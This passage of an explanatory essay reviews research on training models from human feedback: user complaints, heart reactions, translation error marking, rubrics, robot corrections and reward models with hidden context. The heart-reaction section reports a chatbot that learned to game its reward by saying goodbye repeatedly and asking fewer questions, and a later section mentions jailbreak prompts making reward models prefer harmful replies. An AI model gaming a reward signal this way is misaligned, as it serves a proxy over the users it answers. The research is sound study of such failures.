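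The order of the three levels is more certain than the size of the gains. The researchers tested the two weaker levels on only 100 answers for each type of error, and they report the smaller model's repair rate without feedback as 49.2% in one place and 42.7% in another. The feedback was also better than most people could provide, since the model that planted each error also wrote the feedback on it. A human reviewer will sometimes name the wrong fault, which may be worse than saying only that the answer is wrong, because it draws attention away from the real fault.

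This experiment measures how well models repair a faulty answer when they are given that answer and feedback on it. It did not update their weights or test them on new requests. Of the three groups in the test described at the beginning, it covers only the corrected case.

### Training on what users write

Chatbot users often give corrective feedback unasked, by complaining or rephrasing a request, but researchers disagree about whether it improves later answers. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to classify the messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of user messages retried an earlier request and included some feedback, while only about 1% were praise.

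In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether the content of such complaints is useful for training. They collected replies that users had complained about and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new ones, either from the original request alone or from the request, the first reply and the complaint. They trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new replies and used GPT-4 to grade the models' answers on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions written for testing. WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users, of which they used 500.

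| Source of conversations and trained model | MT-Bench, complaint withheld | MT-Bench, complaint used | WildBench, complaint withheld | WildBench, complaint used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped in three of the four comparisons on MT-Bench and made no difference in the fourth. On WildBench, it lowered the score every time. Vicuna ended below the 26.0 it had scored before this training.

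Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that automatic judges often miss real fixes. They looked at cases where the answer written with feedback had removed the error and the answer written without it had not, so the judge should always have preferred the first. For planted errors, it did so in 81% of the smaller model's cases but only 55% of the larger model's. For feedback from real conversations, the figures were 54% and 34%. In the remaining cases, the judge chose the other answer or called a tie.

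The judge could recognise these errors in isolation, preferring the original answer at least 96% of the time over a copy that differed only in the planted error. It did worse when the two answers also differed in other ways. Answers written without feedback contained more changes of style, such as tone and formatting, and the judge apparently gave these too much weight. Judges were also less accurate on errors that a capable model could not repair unaided, where feedback is most useful.

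This is a strong objection to one part of the work by Liu, Zhang and Choi. Before training anything, they had a reward model compare replies rewritten using the complaint with replies rewritten without it. It preferred the reply that used the complaint only 19% of the time when it scored replies against the original request alone, and 48% when it was also given the complaint. A reward model that overlooks fixes could produce these figures even if the complaints were very useful.

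Judge bias is a weaker reply to the training results. GPT-4 graded both benchmarks and gave higher marks on MT-Bench to most of the models trained with complaints, which rules out a general bias against them. A bias confined to hard questions could still explain the results, and it would fit the finding that judges fail on errors that are hard for models to repair, but it would have to account for a drop of 20 points in one case. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold in training, but they trained no models to test this.

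The training data suggest two other explanations. The first is that many of the messages treated as complaints were not complaints. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in the conversations, and when they tested it on whole conversations, only 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback.

Second, a valid complaint may apply only to the person who made it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues mention a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. A vegan recipe is the right response to that complaint, but the model is trained on the original request paired with the new reply, so this example teaches it to give vegan recipes to everybody who asks for pasta. They used a model to sort real feedback, and it classified only 48% of cases as containing a lesson for all users with the same request. They removed the rest from their data. Similarly, Liu, Zhang and Choi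 suggest that learning to guess unspoken wishes makes a model worse at following the detailed instructions in WildBench.

Jin and colleagues deal with both problems in their training method. They discard a rewritten reply if a reward model scores it below the original, and they report that this filtering was essential. They also include a summary of the user's known preferences in the input, so the model can learn to give vegan recipes to people who want them.

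The researchers also ran an experiment on mathematics, where answers can be checked without relying on a judge's taste. Simulated users pointed out where a solution went wrong, with remarks such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", but never gave the correction. After training on solutions revised in response to these remarks, Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The improvement carried over to new problems, but the two figures alone do not show how much of it came from the remarks and how much from practice on revised solutions. The remarks were also more reliable than a real user's would be, because they were derived from a dataset in which people had already marked each step as right or wrong.

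Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid rewritten replies altogether. Their method asks how likely the model would have been to write each word of its reply if it had already seen the user's next message. For word i of a reply y to a conversation x, followed by the user's message o, the training signal is

A_i = log [ P(y_i | x, o, earlier words) / P(y_i | x, earlier words) ]

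Suppose a user asks for a plain yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains. If the complaint lowers the model's probability for "water" from 0.6 to 0.15, the signal for that word is log(0.15/0.6), or about −1.4, and training makes the word less likely. The changes in probability can identify the superfluous words even though the user hasn't pointed to them. A follow-up that changes none of the probabilities has no effect.

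Training four small models on 14,000 real conversations raised their scores on IFEval, an instruction-following test that a program can mark, by between 0.2 and 1.3 points. Their scores on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro changed by between −0.1 and +0.8. On a set of hard prompts, many of them mathematics and coding problems, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score rose from 14.0 to 15.5 and the 4-billion-parameter model's fell from 9.0 to 7.8. So users' messages can improve answers to new requests, but the gains on tests that do not depend on a judge are small, and much smaller than the gains from showing a model feedback on the answer it is repairing.

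### Marking words, replacing them or writing freely

An employer can require a level of detail that users rarely volunteer. *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models* (Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of reviewers' time each level of detail takes and how much it improves a model. Participants received short video clips with written descriptions, half of which contained errors. Each participant used one of four methods for up to 100 clips or 30 minutes: answering yes or no, marking the wrong words, replacing the wrong words, or writing whatever they liked. After exclusions, 136 people remained, with 31 to 35 using each method. Their median age was 20, and they received extra course credit.

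Yes-or-no answers were the fastest, followed by marking words. Replacing words and writing free text took much longer, and overall the two took about the same time. Shahriari and colleagues also scored the quality of the feedback by dividing each description into parts, such as the person, the action and the object, and counting the parts each participant handled correctly. Free text had the highest average score. But participants who wrote free text sped up towards the end of the session, and in the last quarter their scores fell below those of people who marked or replaced words.

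The quality scores somewhat favour free text because participants could earn extra points for adding correct details, which yes-or-no answers don't allow. The decline within half an hour is harder to dismiss. A company whose reviewers write explanations all day may get worse ones than a short trial would suggest.

In the second part of the study, the researchers trained two video-and-text models to judge whether a description was accurate. The last row gives the results when a language model first turned the replaced words into full sentences.

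| Feedback | Accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Accuracy of Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong words marked | 80% | 57% |
| Wrong words replaced | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |
| Wrong words replaced, then rewritten as sentences | 85% | 82% |

Shahriari and colleagues conclude that more specific feedback generally produces more accurate models, and that yes-or-no answers are a low-effort alternative. The evidence for this is weak because they trained on 80 clips and tested on ten, so a difference of ten points may be due to one clip.

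Another problem is that the test prompts included the user's feedback along with the description, and then asked whether the information was accurate. With yes-or-no feedback, the model could repeat the user's "no". A high score may therefore mean only that the model understands feedback about the clip it was given. To find out whether the model has become better at checking descriptions nobody has reviewed, the researchers would have to leave the feedback out of the test.

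The researchers had a language model rewrite the descriptions using the simpler kinds of feedback, hoping to get the benefits of free text without asking users to write it. For Video-LLaVA, this raised accuracy from 68% to 82% when users had supplied the replacement words. Accuracy fell from 57% to 39% when they had only marked the wrong words, and from 65% to 26% when they had only answered yes or no. A "no" does not contain the right description, so the language model had to invent one. The test set is tiny, but a drop of 39 points is large, and it is what one would expect given how many explanations a bare "wrong" leaves open.

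### Training on heart reactions

An advantage of bare reactions is that millions of people will give them without being paid. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart reactions that people can add to replies from Meta's chatbot. About one reply in a thousand gets a heart.

The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict whether a reply would receive a heart. They then used it, along with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, each of the three versions answered at least a million prompts.

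| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The researchers estimated the gain at between 19% and 37% for the higher weight and between 1% and 19% for the lower one. They treated every prompt as independent, but they had assigned whole users to each version, and one user may send many prompts. The real ranges are therefore probably wider, which leaves the smaller gain in some doubt.

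People tend to add a heart when they end a conversation on a friendly note, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. The reward model could not distinguish hearts given for a good answer from hearts given on leaving, so it rewarded saying goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, and the version that gave hearts more weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still writing. The reward model also tended to penalise justified refusals and distinguished poorly between true and false replies.

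A missing heart is even less informative. It counted as a negative example in training, although 99.9% of replies get no heart and most of those cannot have been bad.

The reactions worked well for predicting averages. Han and colleagues compared the reward model's mean score for ten versions of the chatbot with the change in hearts each version produced in live use, and found a correlation of 0.95. None of those ten had been trained to collect hearts. Once a model is trained to score well on the reward model, it can gain by exploiting any feature that happens to predict hearts, and the correlation may no longer hold. It is therefore less risky for a company to use such reactions to monitor its drafting model than to train the model on them.

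### Translators who mark errors

Reviewers can also choose from a fixed list of faults, which is quicker to process than free text and still records the reason. Researchers who evaluate translations have a well-developed scheme of this kind, called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which the evaluator marks each error and records its category and severity. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021) uses a version that deducts 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error, and 0.1 for a minor punctuation error.

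If a major error counts 5 points and a minor error 1, a translation with one major and two minor errors has the same penalty, 7, as one with seven minor errors. Like any overall score, the total hides this difference. A developer deciding what to fix, or a learner that must know which words to change, needs the marked errors as well as the total.

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark errors in this way in translations from a 2020 competition, and compared the results with simpler ratings by crowdworkers and by professionals. The crowdworkers' ratings correlated poorly with the professionals' error marks and ranked the competing systems quite differently. Many automatic measures agreed with the error marks better than the crowdworkers' ratings did.

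These comparisons take the error marks as the standard, so they cannot show that marking errors is the better method. Better evidence comes from the human translations that the competition included alongside the machine ones. The human translations came out far ahead when professionals marked errors, but no gap that large appeared when crowdworkers rated the translations or when professionals used simpler methods. If the human translations really were much better, as one would expect, the professionals' knowledge revealed this only when the format made them look for specific errors.

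The study therefore partly separates expertise from format. It covers professionals with and without error categories, but crowdworkers only without them, so we cannot tell whether the categories would help anyone who used them or only people who can already recognise a mistranslation.

Evaluators who mark errors still disagree with one another. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites pairwise agreement of 0.584 for English to German and 0.412 for Chinese to English, which it describes as significantly better than agreement on the simpler scales. Error marking has since become a common standard for testing automatic measures of translation quality at the annual WMT competition. In 2022, eleven professional translators marked errors for those two language pairs. In the 2023 paper, language models imitated the procedure by listing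 major and minor errors.

### Expert criteria as training rewards

For general-purpose language models, the nearest equivalent is a rubric, a list of criteria written for a particular request. For the guest whose host cancelled, the rubric might require the reply to offer $400, give a deadline and not blame the guest. A language model checks a reply against each criterion, and the result is the reward in training. The expert writes the list only once per request, however many replies the learner tries, and the list shows why a reply lost marks.

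*Autorubric* (2026) describes a small trial using 402 requests, each with an average of 7.4 yes-or-no criteria curated by experts. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on four fifths of the requests. On the other 81, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, or roughly one more criterion met in every three or four replies. But 0.795 was the best of ten measurements made during training, and the researchers chose it using the same 81 requests. The highest of ten noisy measurements would probably be above the starting value even if training had achieved nothing, so the true gain is likely to be smaller. The grading cost only about $12, so repeating the trial with new test requests would be cheap.

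It also had no control to show what the experts contributed. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) comes closer to testing this, using HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. Language models wrote the training rubrics, in some cases with access to a reference answer for each request. Training on rubrics written with reference answers gave consistently better results. Rubrics with a broad range of criteria also worked better than rubrics limited to the essentials. The researchers take the benefit of reference answers as evidence for the value of expert input. However, models wrote all the training rubrics, so the experiment didn't compare them with rubrics written by experts.

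Experts' time is expensive, so several groups have tried to generate rubrics like the ones experts write. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports tests in which rubrics that a model wrote without examples shared little wording with human-written ones and overlapped only moderately in meaning. Further training brought the wording closer, but not always the meaning.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) starts with several generated rubrics, chooses the one that best distinguishes between replies, then adds missing criteria and removes shallow ones. Across five benchmarks, the resulting scores agreed with scores from expert-written rubrics 9% better than those of the best rival method. A Qwen3.5-9B model trained on these rubrics also did 4.5% better on HealthBench than one trained on a rival method's rubrics. Both figures compare ways of generating rubrics, so they don't measure how much a developer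 would lose or gain by using generated rubrics instead of expert-written ones.

None of these rubric experiments varied both expertise and format independently. Shahriari and colleagues varied the format but drew all their reviewers from one group, while Donhauser and colleagues, in the study of restaurant reviews, varied only the annotators. A proper test would have experts and crowdworkers each judge the same replies twice, once by overall preference and once against named criteria. Researchers would then train the same learner on each of the four sets of judgements. Without such a test, an improvement after training on an expert's rubric might come from the expert's knowledge or just from having written criteria.

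## When the learner cannot represent the distinction

An accurate, specific and well-recorded correction may not improve anything beyond the corrected case if the learner cannot tell that case apart from others that need a different answer. The learner may never receive the relevant fact, may be unable to use it, or may have seen too few examples, and its outputs alone may not show which of these is the problem.

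### Telling the three problems apart

The drafting model lacked a fact because it never received the booking record, but supplying the record may not be enough. Suppose a reward model scores each reply with a weighted sum of two features, whether the reply offers a full refund and whether the host cancelled. Both replies in a comparison answer the same guest, so the second feature has the same value for both and drops out of the difference between their scores. Training therefore never changes that feature's weight, and the model ends up preferring a full refund for everybody. The model needs a combined feature, "the reply offers a full refund and the host cancelled", or a form that can combine inputs, such as a network with hidden units. Samuel's linear formula for checkers had this problem whenever the value of one property depended on another.

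A network that has hidden units and receives the booking record could represent the rule but may not have learned it yet. It has to learn from examples that the cancellation matters and the guest's name and length of stay do not.

The table shows what a developer might see in each case. Training error is the share of corrected cases that the learner still gets wrong, and held-out error is the share it gets wrong among similar cases it did not train on. The reviewers follow the rule exactly, and hosts made 70% of the cancellations. The figures for the network are invented, while the others follow from the example.

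| Problem | Training error | Held-out error | Held-out error with four times the corrections | Held-out error with the combined feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No booking record | 30% | 30% | 30% | nothing to compute it from |
| Record supplied, features separate | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Flexible network, too few examples | 1% | 22% | 9% | 4% |

Low training error with high but falling held-out error suggests that more corrections will help. A good feature also helps, because it leaves the learner with less to learn from the examples.

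The first two rows show the same errors, so error rates alone cannot show whether the fact or the feature is missing. To find out, a competent reviewer can judge some cases from exactly the inputs the learner receives. If she cannot tell which refund is right either, the inputs lack the necessary fact. If she can, the problem is the learner's features or form, and a more flexible learner trained on the same inputs should do better.

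A large network can memorise the answer for each booking number, so its training error may be close to zero even when the record is missing. A more reliable sign of the missing record is a held-out error that stops falling as corrections accumulate. A candidate feature may also help only because it is correlated with the right one. Guests whose host cancelled probably write angrier messages, so adding a feature for anger would lower the error somewhat, but the system would give polite guests the wrong refund. A developer who tries many candidate features should confirm the best one on fresh cases, since one may look useful by chance.

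### A robot that learns from pushes

Robot arms make the effect of a missing feature easy to calculate, because their objectives often contain only a few features. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied an arm that carries a cup while a person stands next to it and pushes it when it does something wrong. The robot plans the path with the lowest cost, which is a weighted sum of features:

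cost = θ_1 · Φ_1 + θ_2 · Φ_2 + …

Φ_1 is the total of the first feature along the whole path, and θ_1 is its weight. After a push, the robot bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push and compares the features of the two paths. The standard update is

new θ = θ − α · (Φ of the pushed path − Φ of the planned path)

where α is the step size. The minus sign is there because the weights are costs. If the person pushes the arm higher, the update makes height cheaper.

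Suppose the robot has two features, each summed over ten points along the path. One is the cup's height above the table, h, in metres, with a weight of 1. The other is the squared difference between h and 0.6 m, the height of the shelf where the robot picked up the cup, with a weight of 1.25. Each point then adds h + 1.25 · (0.6 − h)² to the total the robot minimizes. This amount is smallest when h is 0.2 m, so the robot carries the cup 20 cm above the table.

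The path crosses a laptop, for which the robot has no feature. A person pushes the arm sideways to protect the laptop, and the push happens to lift the cup by 5 cm along the whole path. The total height rises from 2.0 to 2.5. With a step size of 1, the weight on height falls from 1 to 0.5. The other weight stays the same because this robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, a rule some such systems use because people usually mean to correct one thing at a time. The robot's preferred height above the table has doubled to 40 cm, but it still crosses the laptop because nothing in its cost function refers to laptops. A second push of the same kind would reduce the weight on height to zero and raise the cup to 60 cm.

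Suppose the robot now has a third feature, with an initial weight of zero, that measures how far the cup intrudes into a 30 cm circle around the laptop. If the planned path passes through the circle at three points, 0, 10 and 10 cm from its centre, the total intrusion is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.7 m. The pushed path avoids the circle, so this feature changes by −0.7, more than height does. Its weight rises to 0.7, and the weight on height stays at 1. The robot now learns to avoid the laptop from the same push, using the same update rule.

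### Estimating whether the robot understood the push

A robot without the laptop feature can at least notice that the push was an odd way to change the height. Someone who wanted the cup higher would have pushed it up. Bobu and colleagues therefore compare the person's push, u, with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, u*. Their estimate of confidence is

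β = k / (2 · (|u|² − |u*|²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push. Suppose the person pushes with 5 units of force sideways and 1 unit upwards, and 1 unit upwards would have been enough for the change in height. With three dimensions, β is 3 / (2 · (26 − 1)), or 0.06. If the sideways part had been only 0.2 units, β would have been 37.5.

To learn which values of β are typical, the researchers had 12 people each make one push to correct the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person or its angle. They then calculated β as if the robot had known different sets of features, so the same push could count as explained in one calculation and unexplained in another. Unexplained pushes had values close to zero, while the values for explained pushes were higher on average but varied widely.

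The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0017), but it accounts for only about 2% of the variation, by the usual conversion of the reported test statistic. A few very large values may inflate the remaining variation. Still, a single push will often leave the robot's inference uncertain.

The robot uses these typical values to turn β into a factor w between 0 and 1, which is roughly the probability that its known features explain the push. The update becomes

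new θ = θ − α · w · (Φ of the pushed path − Φ of the planned path)

If w is 0.1 in the laptop example, the weight on height falls only to 0.95, and the cup rises from 20 cm to 22 cm instead of 40 cm.

In a user study, another 12 people corrected the robot during four tasks. In two, it carried the cup too high, and in the other two, it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Everyone used both the standard update and the scaled one without knowing how either worked. Bobu and colleagues measured regret, the difference in features between the desired path and the actual one, and how far the weights moved during learning.

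When the feature was missing, the scaled update produced significantly lower regret (p = 0.001) and less wandering. When the robot had the feature, neither measure differed significantly, although 12 people are too few to rule out a small loss from scaling. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the scaled update. They reported no significant difference in whether the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted, which makes sense because the method helps by reducing how many wrong things the robot learns.

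### When confidence is misleading

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) reports the same user study and extends the idea to demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task. Twelve people moved a coffee cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop.

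When people tried to avoid the laptop, the robot had high confidence in the right weights after 10 of the 12 demonstrations. Its confidence was low when they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a goal for which it had no feature. But from a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person also happened to avoid the laptop. After one of these, the robot was confident that the person cared about the laptop.

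The opposite error also occurred. The robot had a feature for distance from the table, but it summed that distance along the whole path, so the ideal demonstration would have lowered the cup to the table immediately and kept it there. Most people lowered it gradually, and their demonstrations looked like poor attempts at every objective the robot could represent. The robot identified the right objective only from all 12 demonstrations together.

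The more features a robot has, the more likely it is that one of them fits a person's correction by chance, so its confidence becomes a less reliable sign of whether it can represent what the person meant. Bobu and colleagues consider this a fundamental difficulty that only more, and more varied, examples can reduce. Low confidence can also come from a wrong assumption about how people push the robot. For example, someone standing in an awkward place may not be able to push it straight up.

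Even when the estimate is right, scaling down the update only prevents damage. In the laptop example, a factor of zero would keep the cup at 20 cm, but the robot would still carry it over the laptop after the hundredth push. To benefit from the correction, the robot has to acquire the missing feature, and it can at least use low confidence to decide when to ask for help.

### Feature traces

A person can teach a missing feature separately. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) have the robot request "feature traces" when its existing features cannot explain a person's push. To teach distance from a laptop, the person places the robot's arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance seems comfortable, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

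The feature should decrease throughout a trace, so every pair of positions provides a comparison. A trace of 39 positions, the average in the experiments, contains 741 pairs. A small neural network learns the feature from these comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula, with feature values in place of rewards. Training also treats the starting points of different traces as ties, and does the same for the end points, so that "very close to the laptop" has about the same value in every trace.

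The robot then uses the earlier push, which it could not explain, to set the new feature's weight. The traces teach the robot to recognize closeness to a laptop, and the push teaches it that being close is undesirable. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore classify feature traces as purely supplementary feedback, meaning that the robot needs another kind of feedback to use what it learns from them.

A person familiar with the method taught a real robot arm six features, including keeping a cup upright and staying away from people. The researchers compared each learned feature with the intended one at 10,000 positions throughout the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. For most features, the error kept falling as they added traces, as one would expect if the learner had enough capacity and lacked only examples. The arm learned the hardest feature, which penalised moving between two objects,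 only approximately.

The network also picked up accidental correlations from irrelevant inputs when the researchers trained it on both positions and orientations, so they gave it only one or the other. Someone therefore had to know in advance whether the missing feature concerned where the cup was or how the robot held it.

Bobu and colleagues also compared traces with ordinary demonstrations. The demonstration learner was a larger network given the same known features and the raw positions, so it too could in principle have represented distance from the laptop. The rewards learned with traces were closer to the intended ones in all three tasks and for every amount of data, even though the demonstrations were longer than the traces, at 61 positions on average. Adding demonstrations, up to the ten they tried, did not steadily reduce the error. A learner with few examples gets more from traces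 because each trace isolates one feature, while a demonstration mixes together everything the person cares about.

Twelve people new to the method then taught three features in a simulator. Their features were much closer to an expert's than to an untrained network's, and the resulting rewards still outperformed those learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real robot. But the participants all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. In real use, people would have to work out for themselves what they objected to, and someone who finds a robot's movements uncomfortable may not know exactly which movements are comfortable.

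A later version, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), also lets people teach all the features first, one at a time, and then demonstrate how to combine them.

### Changing the scene instead of the path

When a person moves a robot's arm away from a laptop, the arm's distance from everything else on the table changes too. If a cup stands beside the laptop, the same correction moves the arm away from both. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, October 2026) proposes changing the robot's surroundings instead of its path. The robot replays its motion, and the person moves an object in an extended-reality display until the motion is acceptable. Speed, posture and path length stay the same, so the improvement can only come from moving the object.

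They tested this with several learners in three situations. In the simplest, the robot had to avoid a laptop. Every learner managed this from ordinary traces, although one needed more of them. Only one learner, a "relational" model, produced as good a feature from edits as it had from traces. It processes each object separately, using the object's type, its position relative to the robot's hand, and attributes such as whether it is open or fragile.

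The second situation added a harmless cup beside the laptop. Every learner trained on ordinary traces came to avoid the area around both objects, although only the laptop mattered. The relational model learned a feature close to the right one from edits that moved the laptop away. Two models that computed relations between objects inside a network learned to avoid too wide an area.

The relational model had separate inputs for laptops and cups, so it could already represent the distinction, but it lacked an example in which the two objects were apart. Ordinary traces with the cup in different places might also have supplied one, so the result does not show that edits are necessary.

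In the third situation, the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. The training data were ordinary traces with an open cup and an equal number with a closed cup, for which the person had no preference. The 2020 method receives no information about whether a cup is open, so it learned the same feature for both. The two network-based models brought the error for closed cups close to zero.

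Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves and ran each condition with five random seeds. They plan a user study to find out when people would naturally move the robot and when they would move an object instead. Moving objects will not replace pushing the robot, because a person cannot show a robot that it should move more slowly by rearranging a table.

### One score for evaluators who disagree

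Reward models for language have thousands of learned features instead of a few hand-made ones. Developers usually train the whole network, as Liu and colleagues explain, so the features can change in response to corrections. Missing features are therefore less of a problem than in a robot arm. But a standard reward model gives each reply a single score, and no set of features can overcome that restriction.

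Suppose three reviewers rank replies A, B and C. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A model that gives each reply a single score cannot reproduce this cycle, which is why Tesauro built single scores into his backgammon network. The best the Bradley–Terry model can do is give all three replies the same score and predict 50% for each pair instead of 67%. Each reviewer is consistent, and adding more reviewers with the same three rankings in equal numbers would not improve the predictions.

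In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) treat such conflicts as a case of "hidden context", which is anything that affects an evaluator's judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples are the evaluator's identity, the standard she is applying, or a document she has read that was not given to the model. They prove that a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, ranks replies by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a reply is preferred to each of the others.

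The consequences can be odd. Suppose a guest could receive a terse reply, a friendly one or a long friendly one. Sixty per cent of evaluators are in a hurry and rank the replies in that order. The other 40 per cent rank the friendly reply first, the long one second and the terse one last.

| Reply | Beats terse | Beats friendly | Beats long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
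| Friendly | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long and friendly | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most people prefer the terse reply to either alternative, but the friendly reply has the higher average, so it gets the highest score. The fitted model gives the friendly reply a 58% chance of beating the terse one, although only 40% of people prefer it. Without the long reply in the data, the terse reply would have scored highest.

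Evaluators can also exploit this. If those in a hurry falsely reported preferring the long reply to the friendly one, the friendly reply's average would drop to 40% and the terse reply would win.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one reply to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an assistant for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to each of the 20% of users who need it and −1 point to each of the others. On average it is worth 0.2 · 10 − 0.8 · 1 = 1.2 points, so the assistant should include it. But 80% of users would prefer the reply without it, so the reward model would score that reply higher by ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4.

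They prove that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Numerical ratings of the benefit could recover it if people used the same scale, but they often don't, as the strict and lenient reviewers showed. Averaging ratings also gives the most influence to whoever reports the strongest feelings.

### Detecting hidden context

To detect the problem, Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that give each reply a range of possible scores instead of one number. They then calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between replies rather than from hidden context.

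One test of the method used a public dataset from Anthropic in which evaluators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward model's input does not include the standard used, so pooling the halves deliberately creates hidden context. With one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. With another version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. r² fell after pooling in both versions, but 0.53 was the result for the combined data in one and for the harmlessness data alone in the other, so r² is useful only for comparisons within one version.

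A low r² also does not show why evaluators differ, because the definition of hidden context includes ordinary noise, such as an evaluator's momentary lapse. Separating noise from different standards requires having evaluators judge some cases twice.

The researchers tested the effect of mixing the standards on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They paired a safe reply with a harmful one for each prompt. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply for 25% of the prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on harmlessness. One of the new models preferred the harmful reply for 13% of the prompts when it scored each reply by the bottom of its range. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, two points below the ordinary model's.

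If a developer knows which standard each evaluator used, it is simpler to give the model that standard as an input or to train a separate model for each standard. The method is more useful when evaluators have interpreted the same instructions differently and nobody has noticed.

### Several reward modules

Another approach is to give the reward model a richer form. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses several reward modules side by side, called "experts" although they are parts of a network, not people. For each trajectory (a recorded stretch of behaviour), a "router" assigns weights to the modules, and the final score is the weighted average of their scores.

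The researchers trained the model on people's comparisons of simulated robots and used its scores to train the robots' behaviour. On six walking and running tasks with labels from 100 crowdworkers, average performance was 77.4 with one module, 81.6 with two and 84.3 with four, on a scale where an expert scores 100. Results varied by about 3 points between runs, so the 6.9-point gain from one module to four is more certain than the gain from either step alone.

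More modules also mean more adjustable weights, so some of the gain may come from having a larger model. One result suggests that size is not the whole explanation. When the researchers used only ten annotators but kept the total number of comparisons the same, the four-module model was hardly better than the one-module model, and its advantage grew as they added annotators. A benefit from size alone should have appeared with ten annotators too.

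The extra modules did not help on every task. On a door-opening task, the success rate was 81% with one module and 75% with four. On a window-closing task, a much simpler model that evaluated each moment separately did slightly better than both. Yuan and colleagues attribute these results to annotators agreeing about what mattered. Their account of a medium-sized maze is inconsistent, since the one-module model is ahead in the text but 4.7 points behind in the table.

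The router receives information about the robot's behaviour but not about who judged it. The model can therefore apply one standard to running and another to balancing, but it cannot represent two people who disagree about the same pair of trajectories, because the weighted average of the modules' scores is still one score per trajectory. If half the annotators prefer a fast gait and half a steady one, a model with four modules will predict a 50–50 split, as would a model with one module. Predicting which annotator prefers which gait would require information about the annotator.

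### Copying an expert who knows more

Hidden context also affects systems that learn by copying experts instead of from comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues include a case they call partial observability, in which a person can see something that the learning system cannot. Suppose a skilled agent checks the booking record to see who cancelled before she answers each guest, and a model learns from the messages and her replies without seeing the record. She offers a full refund in 70% of cases. A model that reproduces this proportion without knowing who cancelled will choose the wrong refund in 2 · 0.7 · 0.3 = 42% of cases, whereas always offering the full refund would be wrong in only 30%.

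Copying the agent's wording also causes problems. If the agent often writes "I can see that your host cancelled", the model will learn to write that too, even though it has no information about whether the host cancelled. Training on more of the agent's replies would improve the fluency of the sentence without making it more reliable.

If the model can look up bookings, recording the agent's look-up as a separate step helps it learn to check before it answers. If it can't, the company can hide the booking record from the agent while she writes training examples. She would then have to ask who cancelled the booking, and the model can learn to ask guests the same question.

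## When the learner can also fit the evaluator's mistakes

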